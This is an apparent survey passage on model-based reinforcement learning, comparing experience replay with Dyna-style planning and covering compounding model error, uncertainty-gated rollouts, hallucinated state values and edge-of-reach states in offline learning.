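In *A Deeper Look at Planning as Learning from Replay*, van Seijen and Sutton (2015) proved that a model-based method and a model-free method with replay can produce exactly the same sequence of value functions. This equivalence applies to estimating the values of a given policy with linear functions, and it does not carry over directly to neural networks or to choosing actions. They also described a general replay method that behaves like plain temporal-difference learning at one setting and like linear Dyna at another. *True Online TD-Replan(λ)* (2025) continues this work with a parameter that sets how much of its past an agent replays, from none to all of it.

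In a fixed, predictable maze, a replay buffer that stored each observed transition once would return the same next states and rewards as Dyna-Q's table, so the updates would be identical.

Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, turned this into a challenge for learned models in general. A parametric model stores its knowledge in a fixed set of adjustable numbers, such as a neural network's weights. If such a model has learned the recorded transitions perfectly and the agent queries it only where it has data, planning with it is equivalent to experience replay, but slower. An imperfect model used in the same way should do no better, since it differs from the data only by its errors. Sampling from a buffer also takes much less computation than running a network that predicts video frames, although a buffer uses more memory with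 every transition it keeps.

Their second argument is that replacing replay with a model can make learning unstable even if the model is accurate. Their example has two states, each described by a single feature, which is 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. The value estimate has one weight, w, so the states' estimated values are w and 2w. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. From either state, the next state is equally likely to be the first or the second.

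The average next value is then 1.5w, and the average target is 0.99 × 1.5w = 1.485w. If w is 1, an update in the first state raises the estimate from 1 toward 1.485, and an update in the second lowers it from 2 toward 1.485. Multiplying each error by its state's feature gives changes to w in proportion to +0.485 and −1.03. If the agent updates the two states equally often, w shrinks toward 0. If more than about 68% of the updates are in the first state, the increases outweigh the decreases. Both changes scale with w, so w then increases forever.

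The problem in this example is that the agent updates the first state more often than the transitions lead to it, even though the model is correct. Uniform replay of complete episodes avoids this mismatch because the buffer stores each transition into a state along with the transition that followed. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that temporal-difference learning with linear values is stable under this kind of replay. If the agent draws starting states from the buffer but next states from a learned model, the two sets of states can be distributed differently, and the guarantee then no longer holds. Prioritized replay, which favors transitions with large errors, can also lose the guarantee.

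This does not contradict the linear Dyna theorem, in which the choice of starting states does not matter, because linear Dyna uses a different model. It has one feature here, so its F is a single number and cannot predict an average of 1.5 from both 1 and 2. Fitted to equal numbers of visits, F is 0.9, and planning with it converges whichever state the planner favors. A neural network would predict both transitions correctly, but planning with it would no longer be guaranteed to converge regardless of which state the planner favors. Greater accuracy makes the problem worse in this case, which is a reason not to judge a model by prediction error alone.

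Van Hasselt and colleagues do not claim that such divergence is common in practice, but they suggest several ways to reduce the risk. An agent can rely less on bootstrapping by summing rewards over several steps before using a value estimate. It can also run the model for several steps and update its value estimates for the states the model generates, although prediction errors accumulate with each step.

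### Rainbow against SimPLe

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested their position against SimPLe (simulated policy learning), the best-known success of learned models at the time. SimPLe, developed by Kaiser and colleagues, uses a large neural network to predict the frames of Atari games and trains its policy only on simulated experience. In each game it took 102,400 real actions, about two hours of play, and drew 15.2 million samples from its model. Kaiser and colleagues had compared it favorably with Rainbow, which combines Q-learning and replay with several other improvements.

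Rainbow's standard settings suit runs of 50 million interactions. It draws a batch of 32 stored transitions every four steps, starting after 20,000 steps. In a run of only about 100,000 steps, this means it learns nothing during the first fifth and does much less replay than it could. Van Hasselt and colleagues drew a batch after every step, starting after 1,600 steps. They also increased the number of real rewards in each target from 3 to 20.

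This version of Rainbow replayed 3.2 million transitions in total, about a fifth as many as SimPLe simulated. It matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions and exceeded it by roughly 25% after 100,000. It scored higher in 17 of the 26 games.

So a large part of the model's apparent advantage came from a baseline that made too little use of its data. But the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the model, because it compares two complete agents that differ in far more than the source of their training data. The model may also still help in some environments, since Rainbow did not win in nine of the games. Kaiser and colleagues later published a final version of their work, in which SimPLe had the best scores in half of the games, according to *Improving Experience Replay through Modeling of Similar Transitions' Sets* (2021).

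### What a model can do that a buffer cannot

The equivalence between models and replay holds only while the agent queries its model about transitions it has already experienced. A model can also predict the result of an action the agent did not take, based on similar cases, so the agent can simulate the action its current policy would select in an old state. After the environment changes, a corrected model can generate new transitions throughout the affected area, while the buffer still holds the old ones. A model can also run backward from a state to its likely predecessors, including ones from which the agent has never reached that state.

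In *Organizing Experience*, Pan, Zaheer and colleagues (2018) tested several of these advantages by giving Dyna and replay the same kinds of search control. In gridworlds of increasing size, Dyna did no better than replay when both chose updates at random or by the size of the temporal-difference error. Dyna did better only when it could add predecessor states to its queue, and its advantage then grew with the size of the grid. Simulating the current policy's actions improved Dyna further in a larger grid with random outcomes.

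Prioritizing updates without using predecessor states did not help Dyna, and it hurt replay, especially when moves could fail at random. Replay probably suffered because a single unlucky outcome produces a large error, and a buffer that favors large errors then replays that outcome too often. A model that counts outcomes can instead weight each one by how often it has occurred.

For continuous states, Pan and colleagues built a model halfway between a replay buffer and a neural network. It stores a representative selection of real transitions. To predict the result of an action, it finds stored transitions with a similar state and the same action, picks one at random, favoring closer matches, and returns a slightly varied copy of its outcome. It can also use the stored transitions in reverse to generate predecessor states.

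The test task was River Swim, modeled on a fish in a current. Drifting downstream earns 0.005 and reaching the upstream end earns 1, but each stroke upstream usually fails. Every version of Dyna with the new model reached 85% of the best possible cumulative reward within 20,000 steps, and no version of replay did. Dyna with an ordinary neural network as its model performed poorly because the network needed several thousand more steps of data to become accurate, so learning the model used up the real experience that planning was meant to save.

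Running a model backward may also limit the damage from its mistakes. If a forward model predicts the wrong outcome for a real state, the planning update corrupts the value of a state the agent will visit again. A backward model starts from the real state and predicts what came before it. If that prediction is wrong, the update changes the value of a state that may not exist, which does no harm when values are stored in a table. This protection is weaker with a neural network, because an update to an imaginary state also shifts the values of real ones.

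Van Hasselt and colleagues compared forward and backward planning in a small gridworld of four connected rooms, using tabular methods. Backward planning learned faster than forward planning, both with predictable moves and with random slips. When the moves were predictable, it also kept up with replay early on but ended slightly behind. This is probably because a backward model has to predict where the agent came from, which depends on a policy that keeps changing as the agent learns. A forward model avoids this problem because the result of an action depends only on the environment.

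### The shape of planning

Pan and colleagues' results suggest that a model is worth having when it supplies something the buffer lacks. Holland, Talvitie and Bowling (2018), in *The Effect of Planning Shape on Dyna-style Planning in High-dimensional State Spaces*, tested this idea on six Atari games. Their agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which combines Q-learning with a neural network and a replay buffer. After each real step, the agent made 100 predictions with a model and put the simulated transitions in the same buffer as the real ones. The researchers kept this budget fixed and varied its shape, meaning the number and length of the rollouts. The five shapes ranged from one step from each of 100 recent real states to a single rollout of 100 steps, and included ten steps from each of ten states.

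They also included a control that many studies of planning leave out: an agent with no model that made as many updates as the planning agents, all on its own real transitions. Without this control, a reader could not tell whether planning helped because of the simulated data or because the agent trained more.

The first experiment used a perfect model, a copy of the game itself. Simulating single steps was still barely better than the extra updates in five of the six games. A single step from a stored state, even with a new action, rarely leads anywhere the agent has not already been. Longer rollouts did better. The one-step shape scored worst in all six games, and the better shapes came close to an agent with 100 times as much real experience. The results were similar when Holland and colleagues replaced the neural network with a linear learner.

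This is stronger evidence against one-step planning than the comparison of Rainbow and SimPLe, because here only the data changed and the model was perfectly accurate. It also limits what better models could achieve, since even perfect predictions help an agent about as much as extra replay would if it simulates only single steps from its stored states.

With a learned model, longer rollouts have a drawback as well as a benefit, because the model's errors accumulate. Holland and colleagues trained a network in advance on recordings of skilled play and then held it fixed. Planning with it could beat the extra updates in every game except Space Invaders, where the network predicted the bullets poorly. Rollouts of intermediate length were usually best. In Asterix, for example, the score was highest with ten rollouts of ten steps and lower with shorter or longer ones. These results don't measure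 sample efficiency, since the recordings did not count toward the agent's real experience.

In the last experiment the agent learned its model while it played, as in Dyna. The scores were generally lower, but in three games (Asterix, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man) planning still consistently beat the extra updates. Rollouts longer than one step were again best in every game except Space Invaders. Holland and colleagues believed that this was the first time a model learned from scratch had reduced the real experience needed in Atari games. The gain was modest, and they had no rule for choosing the rollout length, which depended on both the game and the model.

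### Replay and models on Atari today

Both approaches are still in use on Atari-100k, which grew out of SimPLe's experiments. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a score of 110.4% for a single system that plays all the games, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replay-based agent with no world model that is also competitive. Using more replay instead of a model has drawbacks, though, and the paper studies two of them. When a network trains many times on the same transitions, errors in its bootstrapped targets can compound, and a few of its weights can grow so large that it adapts poorly to new data.

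A high score by an agent with a world model does not show how much the model contributed. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) froze the trained models of four strong Dyna-style agents and trained a new policy from scratch inside each one. If the models were good simulators, the new policies should have played about as well as the original agents. They scored lower than the original agents in 22 of the 26 games for two of the agents, in 23 for the third, and in all 26 for the fourth. In Pong, the original STORM agent scored 18.7, while a new policy trained inside its model scored −21, which means it lost every point.

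Lu and colleagues suggest that the models may work more as a way to vary recent data than as simulators. During ordinary training, the model only has to be accurate near the situations the current policy encounters, and new real experience keeps correcting it. That would make these agents closer to replay than their design implies. To test this, the researchers froze the models partway through training in Pong and let the policies keep learning. Two of the five agents got worse, a third showed a weaker decline, a fourth did not get worse, and the fifth, STORM, showed no consistent pattern. Constant correction from real data therefore seems to explain part of the gap, but the evidence is weak because each agent had only one training run.

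## How prediction errors grow along a simulated trajectory

In the Atari experiments of Holland and colleagues, the longest rollouts from a learned model often did worse than shorter ones. A model learns to predict the next state from real states, but in a rollout only its first input is real. Every later input is its own previous output. If that output is slightly wrong, the model has to predict from a state unlike any in its training data, where it is probably less accurate. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) points out that from the second step on, error comes from both the imperfect model and its incorrect input. The resulting growth in error is called compounding error.

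*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) gives an example from a simple video game called Shooter. The agent moves a spaceship along the bottom of the screen and fires at three targets. It loses 1 point for each bullet it fires, gains 10 for a hit, and gains 10 more if the hit is in line with the target's bullseye. The bullseyes slide back and forth. The model predicts each pixel from the current image alone, so when a bullseye is in the center of its target, the model can't predict which way it will move, though it can predict everything else perfectly.

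This flaw makes the model useless for planning, even though the agent can score well without hitting any bullseyes. Even the best one-step model of this kind soon produces an image that the game could never show. It was not trained on such images, so it makes more mistakes in the next one, and within a few steps whole targets disappear before a simulated bullet can reach them.

### A bound on the error after k steps

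Suppose that each prediction adds an error of at most e. Suppose also that if two states are a distance d apart, the model's predictions from them after the same action are at most L × d apart. L is the model's sensitivity, or Lipschitz constant. The error after k steps, E_k, then has two parts. The model stretches the error already in its input by a factor of at most L, and it adds up to e of its own:

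E_k ≤ L · E_{k−1} + e

The first step gives e, the second e + Le, and the third e + Le + L²e. Adding up the series gives

E_k ≤ e (L^k − 1) / (L − 1)

or simply ke if L is exactly 1. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this bound that also covers random transitions. The table shows it for a one-step error of 0.01.

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
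|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

All three models perform equally well in a one-step test. With L at 0.9, old errors shrink as new ones are added, and the total cannot exceed e/(1 − L), which is 0.1. With L at 1.1, the total error grows to 57 times the one-step error in 20 steps.

The argument also works with the environment's sensitivity in place of the model's, and the theorem uses whichever is smaller. If the bound uses the model's sensitivity, the model only has to be accurate in real states, but L can be large because a neural network's predictions can change sharply between similar inputs outside its training data. If it uses the environment's sensitivity, the model also has to be accurate in the states it has simulated, for which it may have no data. High accuracy on real transitions alone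 therefore can't guarantee an accurate rollout.

A deterministic linear model can reach the bound, but the bound is often very loose. It assumes that the worst error and the worst stretching found anywhere occur at every step, and that errors never cancel. In a gridworld that Asadi, Misra and Littman describe, L is 2, because a wall can stop an agent in one square while an agent in the next square moves on. Over 20 steps the bound multiplies the one-step error by more than a million, although no two squares in a small grid are more than a few moves apart.

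### Which systems compound errors

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained neural networks to predict simulated linear systems with three state variables, and changed one property of the systems at a time to measure its effect on error growth. Stability had the largest effect. A system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out, if the eigenvalues of the matrix that produces the next state from the current one are all below 1 in magnitude. If any is above 1, disturbances grow. In stable systems, the prediction error soon leveled off. Accuracy fell quickly as the eigenvalues approached 1, and above 1 the systems diverged so fast that computing the error was impractical.

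This resembles the table, but eigenvalues are a better guide to long rollouts than L. For example, if two variables are each multiplied by 0.9 at every step, and the second is also added to the first, both eigenvalues are 0.9. Yet a single step can stretch a small difference by a factor of 1.53, so L is 1.53. With a one-step error of 0.01, the bound based on L is about 93 after 20 steps, while the actual error stays below 0.7.

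Other properties mattered less. More noise in the system made predictions worse overall but did not make errors grow faster along the rollout. Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to 81 had little effect on error growth as long as the researchers limited how strongly the variables influenced one another. The type of network sometimes made a large difference, but the best type changed from one environment to the next. A stable error does not always mean the model is useful, since in most cases the error leveled off only when the predictions were already too poor for control.

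### Too little data and too little capacity

More experience will improve a model in regions where it lacks data, but it won't help a model that lacks capacity, because no setting of that model's parameters fits the environment. Similarly, more training can't teach the Shooter model which way the bullseye is moving, because a single image doesn't show it.

*Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas, Sokota et al., 2020) showed that a model with too little capacity can harm learning in Acrobot, a task in which a simulated gymnast swings on a bar. The agent combined a deep Q-network with model-based value expansion, which runs the model for a few steps from a real state and uses the predicted rewards and final value as a target for Q-learning. Models with 64 or 128 hidden units could speed up learning, but models with 16 or 4 could damage it catastrophically, even though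 they trained on the same kind of data.

The distinction also affects how an agent can detect errors. A common method is to train an ensemble, a set of networks with different random starting weights, and measure how much their predictions disagree. The networks tend to disagree where data is scarce. But if they can represent only straight lines and the true function is a wavy curve, enough data leads them all to the same wrong line, so their agreement doesn't indicate that the error is small.

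### Training a model on its own predictions

One remedy, hallucinated replay (Talvitie, 2014), trains the model to recover from its own mistakes. It starts the model and the environment in the same state and gives them the same actions. After a few steps, the environment is in state s, while the model has drifted to a different state z. Ordinary training would use s as the input and the next real state as the target. Hallucinated replay uses z as the input with the same target. In Shooter, the model learns to turn a garbled image back into one with three whole targets. It still can't predict the bullseyes, but this error no longer corrupts the rest of the screen.

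Talvitie tested hallucinated training in an agent that planned at decision time with random 15-step rollouts, so the evidence for Dyna is indirect. When the bullseyes moved, hallucinated training led to a good policy, while ordinary training of the same type of model failed. With fixed bullseyes, which the model could represent perfectly, ordinary training did better.

Random outcomes can cause this method to penalize correct predictions. Suppose a coin is flipped once and then left alone. It lands heads in the environment, but a perfect model samples tails. The model then correctly predicts that its coin will still show tails, but the training target is heads. The same thing can happen in a deterministic environment if the policy reacts to the state and therefore chooses different actions in the model and the environment. Talvitie's guarantees cover only deterministic environments with action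 sequences that do not depend on the state.

Training can also become unstable, because changing the model changes its future training inputs. If a rollout loses a target that is still in the real next image, the model learns that targets can appear where there were none, and the next round of rollouts contains stranger images. Talvitie found that when one model handled every step, longer training rollouts made performance worse, even with fixed bullseyes. Using a separate model for each step avoids this feedback loop, and short training rollouts reduced it in practice. Dreamer 4, a later video world model, adds noise to past frames for a similar purpose.

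Better training can make long rollouts worthwhile. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) trained a world model for robot control with Hierarchical Forcing. In example rollouts of 100 steps, the model preserved image details that two alternatives lost, although this was a visual comparison rather than a measurement. Longer imagined rollouts also gave better policies within the range tested, possibly because the robot earned a reward only for success, which longer rollouts reached more often.

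### Predicting several steps at once

Another remedy is never to give the model its own output. The multi-step model of Asadi, Kim and colleagues, called M³, has a separate function for each distance ahead. A three-step rollout from state s₁ works like this:

1. The policy chooses a₁ in s₁, and the first function predicts s₂ from s₁ and a₁.
2. The policy chooses a₂ by looking at the predicted s₂. The second function predicts s₃ from s₁, a₁ and a₂.
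3. The policy chooses a₃ by looking at the predicted s₃. The third function predicts s₄ from s₁ and all three actions.

With M³, a wrong prediction of s₂ can still lead the policy to a wrong action, but it never becomes an input to the model. In the paper's bound on value error, a one-step model's mistake counts again for every remaining step, while each of M³'s mistakes counts once. Over eight steps, the weights total 28 for the one-step model and 7 for M³. M³ benefits only if learning to predict eight steps ahead is not much harder than learning to predict one.

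Asadi and colleagues used both kinds of model to compute value targets for an actor-critic agent, averaging five rollouts of up to eight steps. On three small control tasks, Cart Pole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander, M³'s average performance over 100 runs matched or beat the one-step model's. The whole program took less than twice as long to run with M³. The bigger drawback may be that M³ needs more data, since four actions can form 65,536 different eight-step sequences.

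*Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to predict a linear system: an ordinary one-step model, a one-step model trained to make its whole rollout accurate, and a direct multi-step model. When the models were given the full state and the same large amount of data, the ordinary one-step model had the lowest error and the direct multi-step model had the highest. When the models were given only noisy measurements of part of the state, the order reversed, and more data could not remove the ordinary one-step model's disadvantage.

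In one example, disturbances in the real system eventually fade by a factor of about 0.9 per step. A one-step model that uses only one of the two variables learns a factor of 0.99, so its forecasts fade far too slowly. The multi-step model avoids compounding this error by making a separate fit for each forecast distance. In another partially observed system, only the multi-step model produced a controller that kept the system stable. These controllers planned at decision time. The theory is for linear systems, although the prediction errors followed the same order in one small nonlinear example.

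Talvitie's results with fixed and moving bullseyes follow the same pattern. Training the model on one-step predictions makes the best use of the data if the model can represent the environment, but correcting the rollout directly is more likely to help if it can't.

### Stopping where the model is uncertain

An agent can also keep its flawed model and use it only where it is likely to be right. Abbas and colleagues had the model predict a variance σ² for each outcome along with the mean μ. For a real outcome y, the training loss is

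(y − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ²

A larger σ² reduces the first term and increases the second, so the loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error. A model that can't fit some region therefore learns to predict a large variance there, even if the environment is deterministic.

The agent adds up these variances along a rollout and gives less weight to longer targets as the total rises. The weight of a target is proportional to exp(−total variance/τ), so a smaller τ penalizes variance more heavily. These experiments set τ to 0.1, so total variances of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.40 after one, two and three steps give weights of 0.59, 0.40 and 0.01.

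On Acrobot, this made even the model with 4 hidden units useful. The agent learned faster than the same agent without a model and eventually performed equally well. Using ensemble disagreement instead of the learned variance worked about as well early in training, but performance later collapsed, presumably because the networks had converged on similar wrong predictions. Combining the two measures tracked the true error better than either alone. The agent knew the reward function in advance, so these experiments did not test errors in predicted rewards.

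*Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (2020) introduced masked model-based actor-critic (M2AC), which filters simulated transitions instead of weighting targets. M2AC starts rollouts from stored real states, ranks the model's predictions by uncertainty and filters out the less certain ones. It trains an actor-critic agent on the remaining simulated transitions together with real ones, and subtracts a penalty from the reward where the model is uncertain. Because the ranking is relative, the filter can keep bad predictions when all of them are bad and discard good ones when all are good.

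MACURA, the method introduced in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024), instead stops each rollout when ensemble disagreement reaches a threshold, or after ten steps. To set the threshold, it starts a batch of rollouts from real states and measures disagreement after the first step, where the model should be most reliable. It averages the 95th percentile of these measurements with the percentiles from earlier batches, then multiplies the result by a tunable factor. The agent also makes fewer updates when the rollouts produce less data.

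On most of the simulated robots in the MuJoCo benchmark, MACURA learned faster than M2AC and than MBPO, which sets rollout length by a fixed schedule. M2AC and MACURA both later failed on another control benchmark. The gating does not explain MACURA's whole lead on MuJoCo, because MACURA explored with random noise in the main comparison while the other two methods used none, and removing the noise made it substantially worse on the Humanoid task. Replacing the threshold with M2AC's ranking also made MACURA much worse on Humanoid, which is better evidence that the threshold itself helps. A threshold that was too strict destabilized learning, probably because the few remaining simulated transitions were too similar and the value function overfitted to them.

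MACURA assumes that its networks have enough capacity to represent the environment. If they don't, they can agree on a wrong prediction and the rollout will continue, as happened in the later stages of the Acrobot experiment.

Gating also works better if errors don't grow out of control before the agent can detect them. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) studied agents that learn from a fixed dataset and found that layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, limited the size of predicted states and prevented runaway errors. Without it, models trained on random behavior stayed stable under random actions but diverged under the actions of better policies. This is a particular danger for Dyna, where the policy is supposed to improve. With layer normalization, a fixed uncertainty threshold reliably separated out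 the worst errors.

### When a less accurate model plans better

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that none of the known remedies eliminates compounding error, and that low one-step error is not a sufficient goal. Lambert and colleagues, for example, tested a baseline that always predicted zero for every state variable. On their simple linear systems, its long-run error was comparable to that of the neural networks, but it would be useless for control because it predicts the same outcome for every action.

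The model is trained to predict accurately, but the agent needs a good policy. Researchers call this problem objective mismatch, and Lambert and three colleagues examined it in a 2020 paper, *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. In a more recent example, Somalwar and colleagues found that when the full state was visible, the one-step model trained on whole rollouts predicted better than the direct multi-step model as data increased, but its controller improved more slowly.

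The two goals can conflict. For example, a state might have two features, x and y, and a value equal to x. Action A leads to x = 1 and y = 0, while action B leads to x = 0 and y = 10, so A is better.

| | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Squared error per action | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | x = 0.4, y = 0 | x = 0.6, y = 10 | 0.36 | B |
| Model 2 | x = 1, y = 5 | x = 0, y = 5 | 25 | A |

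Model 2 has about 70 times the error of model 1, but planning with it leads to the right choice because all of its error is in a feature that does not affect the value.

Value-aware model learning, which Farahmand and colleagues developed, builds this into the training loss. It penalizes the difference between the expected value of the predicted next state and that of the real one, so an error in y does not increase the loss here. Grimm and colleagues formalized this idea in 2020. They call a model value equivalent to the environment, for a given set of policies and value functions, if it produces the same Bellman updates as the environment for all of them. Model 2 meets this standard for every value function that depends only on x, if it also predicts the rewards correctly. MuZero follows a similar principle: it learns to predict rewards, values and good moves without having to reconstruct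 the board or screen.

The gain depends on knowing which value functions matter. *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that when the value-aware loss is the worst case over all value functions up to a certain steepness, it is equivalent to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Some of those value functions depend on y, so the model still has to predict y.

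A narrower set of value functions lets the model leave out more detail, but it also ties the model to the task. If the reward changes to depend on y, planning with model 2 can't distinguish the two actions, while planning with model 1 ranks them correctly. The agent also has to learn its value function while it learns the model, so early in training a value-aware loss may give no weight to an important feature because the value function doesn't yet depend on it.

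## Learning from the values of states that cannot occur

Compounding error takes several steps to build up, but a single wrong prediction can mislead a Dyna agent. If the model predicts a next state that can't occur, the agent still bootstraps from that state's value, and it can never visit the state to check whether the value is right.

Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Hallucinating Value*. A hallucinated state is a prediction that matches no real state of the environment. Its value is essentially arbitrary because it depends only on the value function's initialization and how the function generalizes. According to their hallucinated value hypothesis, updating the values of real states toward those of simulated states spreads these arbitrary values and damages the policy.

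### A wall that looks better than the goal

Their example is BorderWorld, a grid with a goal in the center and a border of cells that the agent can't enter. Reaching the goal earns 1 and every other move earns 0. Moving west lowers the agent's x coordinate by one almost everywhere, so a neural network will probably predict the same beside the western border. The agent would stay where it is there, so the prediction is off by only one cell.

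Suppose the agent stands beside that border, five moves from the goal. The discount factor is 0.9, and all values started at 1 to encourage exploration. The agent has since learned the route to the goal, which is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.656 because the reward comes on the fifth move. The border cell still has its initial value of 1, so a planning update on the move west gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. This is higher than 0.656, so the agent walks into the wall.

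Hitting the wall produces a real transition from the cell back to itself. With a learning rate of 1, this lowers the value of moving west to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but the next planning update on the same move restores it to 0.9. The error also spreads to the neighboring cell, four moves from the goal, where turning back toward the wall is worth 0.81 and moving toward the goal is worth only 0.729.

Sutton's Dyna-Q would correct its model after one collision, but a neural network may need many. Arbitrary low values are harder to correct because the agent avoids any move that seems to lead to them, as with the pessimistic errors in Sutton's shortcut experiment.

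A predicted state can also be one that occurs in the game but can't be reached from the current state. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) uses a game in which the agent crosses a field of lava to find a sword and a shield before it fights a monster. The agent can't put either item down. A model might predict a board with no agent on it, which never occurs in the game. It might also predict that an agent holding the sword will be without it one step later. The agent may have a good estimate of that second state's value, since it began the game without a sword, but it can't return there in the current episode. The update is then wrong even though the value in its target is accurate.

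### Planning forward and backward

Jafferjee and colleagues compared four versions of Dyna that differ in two ways. The model can run forward or backward. The update can be one-step, using a single reward and the value of the next state, or multi-step, adding up the rewards along the rollout and using only the value at its end.

The table shows what happens when the model runs for two steps from a real state s. F1 and F2 are the states it predicts after s. B1 is the state it predicts just before s, and B2 the one before that.

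| Version | First update | Second update |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, one-step | s toward F1 | F1 toward F2 |
| Forward, multi-step | s toward F1 | s toward F2 |
| Backward, one-step | B1 toward s | B2 toward B1 |
| Backward, multi-step | B1 toward s | B2 toward s |

Both forward versions update a real state toward a predicted one. The one-step version also updates F1, so if F1 is a border cell, its value may gradually fall. In the example, it would have to drop below 0.729 before the wall stopped looking better than the goal. The multi-step version updates only s, so it never corrects the border cell's value.

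In the backward one-step version, the first update is safe because it moves B1's value toward a real state's value. But if B1 is a border cell, B2 may be the real cell next to it, and the second update then moves that real cell's value toward the border cell's value. The agent can avoid this by going back only one step. With multi-step updates, it can go back any number of steps because the target always ends with the value of s, a state it has visited. Jafferjee and colleagues called this fourth version multi-step predecessor Dyna and found no earlier work that used it. Prioritized sweeping also works backward, but with one-step updates.

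Multi-step predecessor Dyna guarantees that the value in the target belongs to a real state, but not that a path to that state exists. If the backward model wrongly predicts that a cell on the far side of a wall leads to s, the update credits that cell with part of the value of s. This is the same kind of error as the prediction that the agent will lose its sword.

The Q-learning target assumes that the agent acts as well as it can after the first move, but the simulated path used in a multi-step update may contain poor moves. Jafferjee and colleagues therefore shortened each path so that every move after the first was the one the agent currently rated best.

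### Tests in BorderWorld and three standard tasks

For the BorderWorld experiment, Jafferjee and colleagues used a 42 × 42 grid, a table of values that all started at 1, and a model that was perfect except that it let the agent enter the border and move around inside it. Each agent took 250,000 real steps and did one round of planning per step, covering all four actions. The researchers averaged 30 runs and reported the best settings for each version.

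Both forward versions and the backward one-step version collected some reward early and then almost none. After 100,000 steps, their value tables had high values for the real cells along the border, which could only have come from planning. The multi-step backward version collected far more reward, and so did a one-step backward version that stopped after a single prediction. This comparison shows that backward planning with one-step updates works in BorderWorld as long as no update uses a simulated state's value.

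The experiment shows that the mechanism can ruin a policy, but Jafferjee and colleagues set up the conditions for it. If the values had started at 0, the agent would have had no reason to head for the border. They therefore also tested three standard tasks without deliberately introducing errors: Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Puddle World (crossing a field while avoiding puddles) and Catcher (catching falling objects). Each model was a neural network fitted to 100,000 transitions from a trained agent that acted at random half the time. The value function was linear in features from another trained network. Its weights started at random, so its initial values were too high for some states and too low for others.

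With these models held fixed, the multi-step backward version did best overall. In Catcher and Puddle World, the other three did worse than Q-learning without planning, so planning hurt their performance. Two results fit the hypothesis less well. In Cart Pole, the forward one-step version beat Q-learning even though it updates toward the values of simulated states. In Puddle World, the backward version limited to one prediction did worse than Q-learning even though it never uses a simulated state's value, so avoiding hallucinated values is not enough to make planning useful. Jafferjee and colleagues suggest that this version passed values back too slowly.

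In another experiment, the models kept learning during the task, with an update every 32 steps. This could have solved the problem, because an agent that chases a hallucinated value collects data where its model is wrong. The multi-step backward version still performed best in Catcher and Puddle World, but the versions were closer together in Cart Pole. Further training generally helped the forward versions more and made some of the backward ones much worse.

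These experiments show which kinds of planning update are safer with the same imperfect model. They don't measure how much real experience an agent needs to learn from scratch, because they don't count the 100,000 transitions or the pretraining of the features. When Jafferjee and colleagues compared the agents in BorderWorld by number of updates rather than real steps, Q-learning beat every version of Dyna, since all its updates used real data.

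### Why a backward model depends on the policy

Multi-step predecessor Dyna has the usual drawback of backward planning, which is that the right predictions change with the policy. Suppose an agent in BorderWorld has just tried to move west and is now in a cell beside the western border. It either came from the cell to the east or was already in the same cell and hit the wall. If its data contain 30 cases of the first kind and 10 of the second, the right prediction is a 75% chance that it came from the east. Once the agent learns to stop hitting the wall, that chance approaches 100%, and the old data become misleading.

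Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt describe backward models as "tethered to a policy" in *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment* (2020). The networks in Jafferjee and colleagues' experiments learned by minimizing squared error, so, like expectation models, they could also predict an impossible average of several predecessors.

An agent that plans backward also needs a way to choose actions, because an ordinary policy gives the action to take in a state, not the action that led there. Jafferjee and colleagues simulated every action, which is possible when there are only a few but not when they are continuous, like a robot's torques. *Bidirectional Model-based Policy Optimization* (2020) instead trains a second policy to choose the action that led to a state, and the agent has to keep that policy up to date too.

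### Failure with a perfect model

Value estimates that are never corrected can cause problems even if the model's predictions are all correct. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) examines agents that learn offline, from a fixed set of recorded transitions with no further access to the environment. Such an agent typically trains a model on the recorded transitions, runs it for k steps from recorded states, and trains an actor-critic learner on the resulting transitions. Designers keep k small to limit compounding error.

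Some states are exactly k steps from the nearest recorded state. The agent can reach such a state only at the end of a rollout, so it never simulates an action from there. The state appears in the training data as a next state, where its value goes into the target, but never as a starting state, where an update could correct its value. Sims and colleagues call it an edge-of-reach state.

An error in the value of a rollout's final state passes back along the rollout, shrinking only by the discount factor at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and five-step rollouts, an overestimate of 100 at the end adds about 96 to the estimate four steps earlier. The policy then favors actions that lead toward the overestimated state, so the agent visits nearby states more often and uses the overestimated value in more targets.

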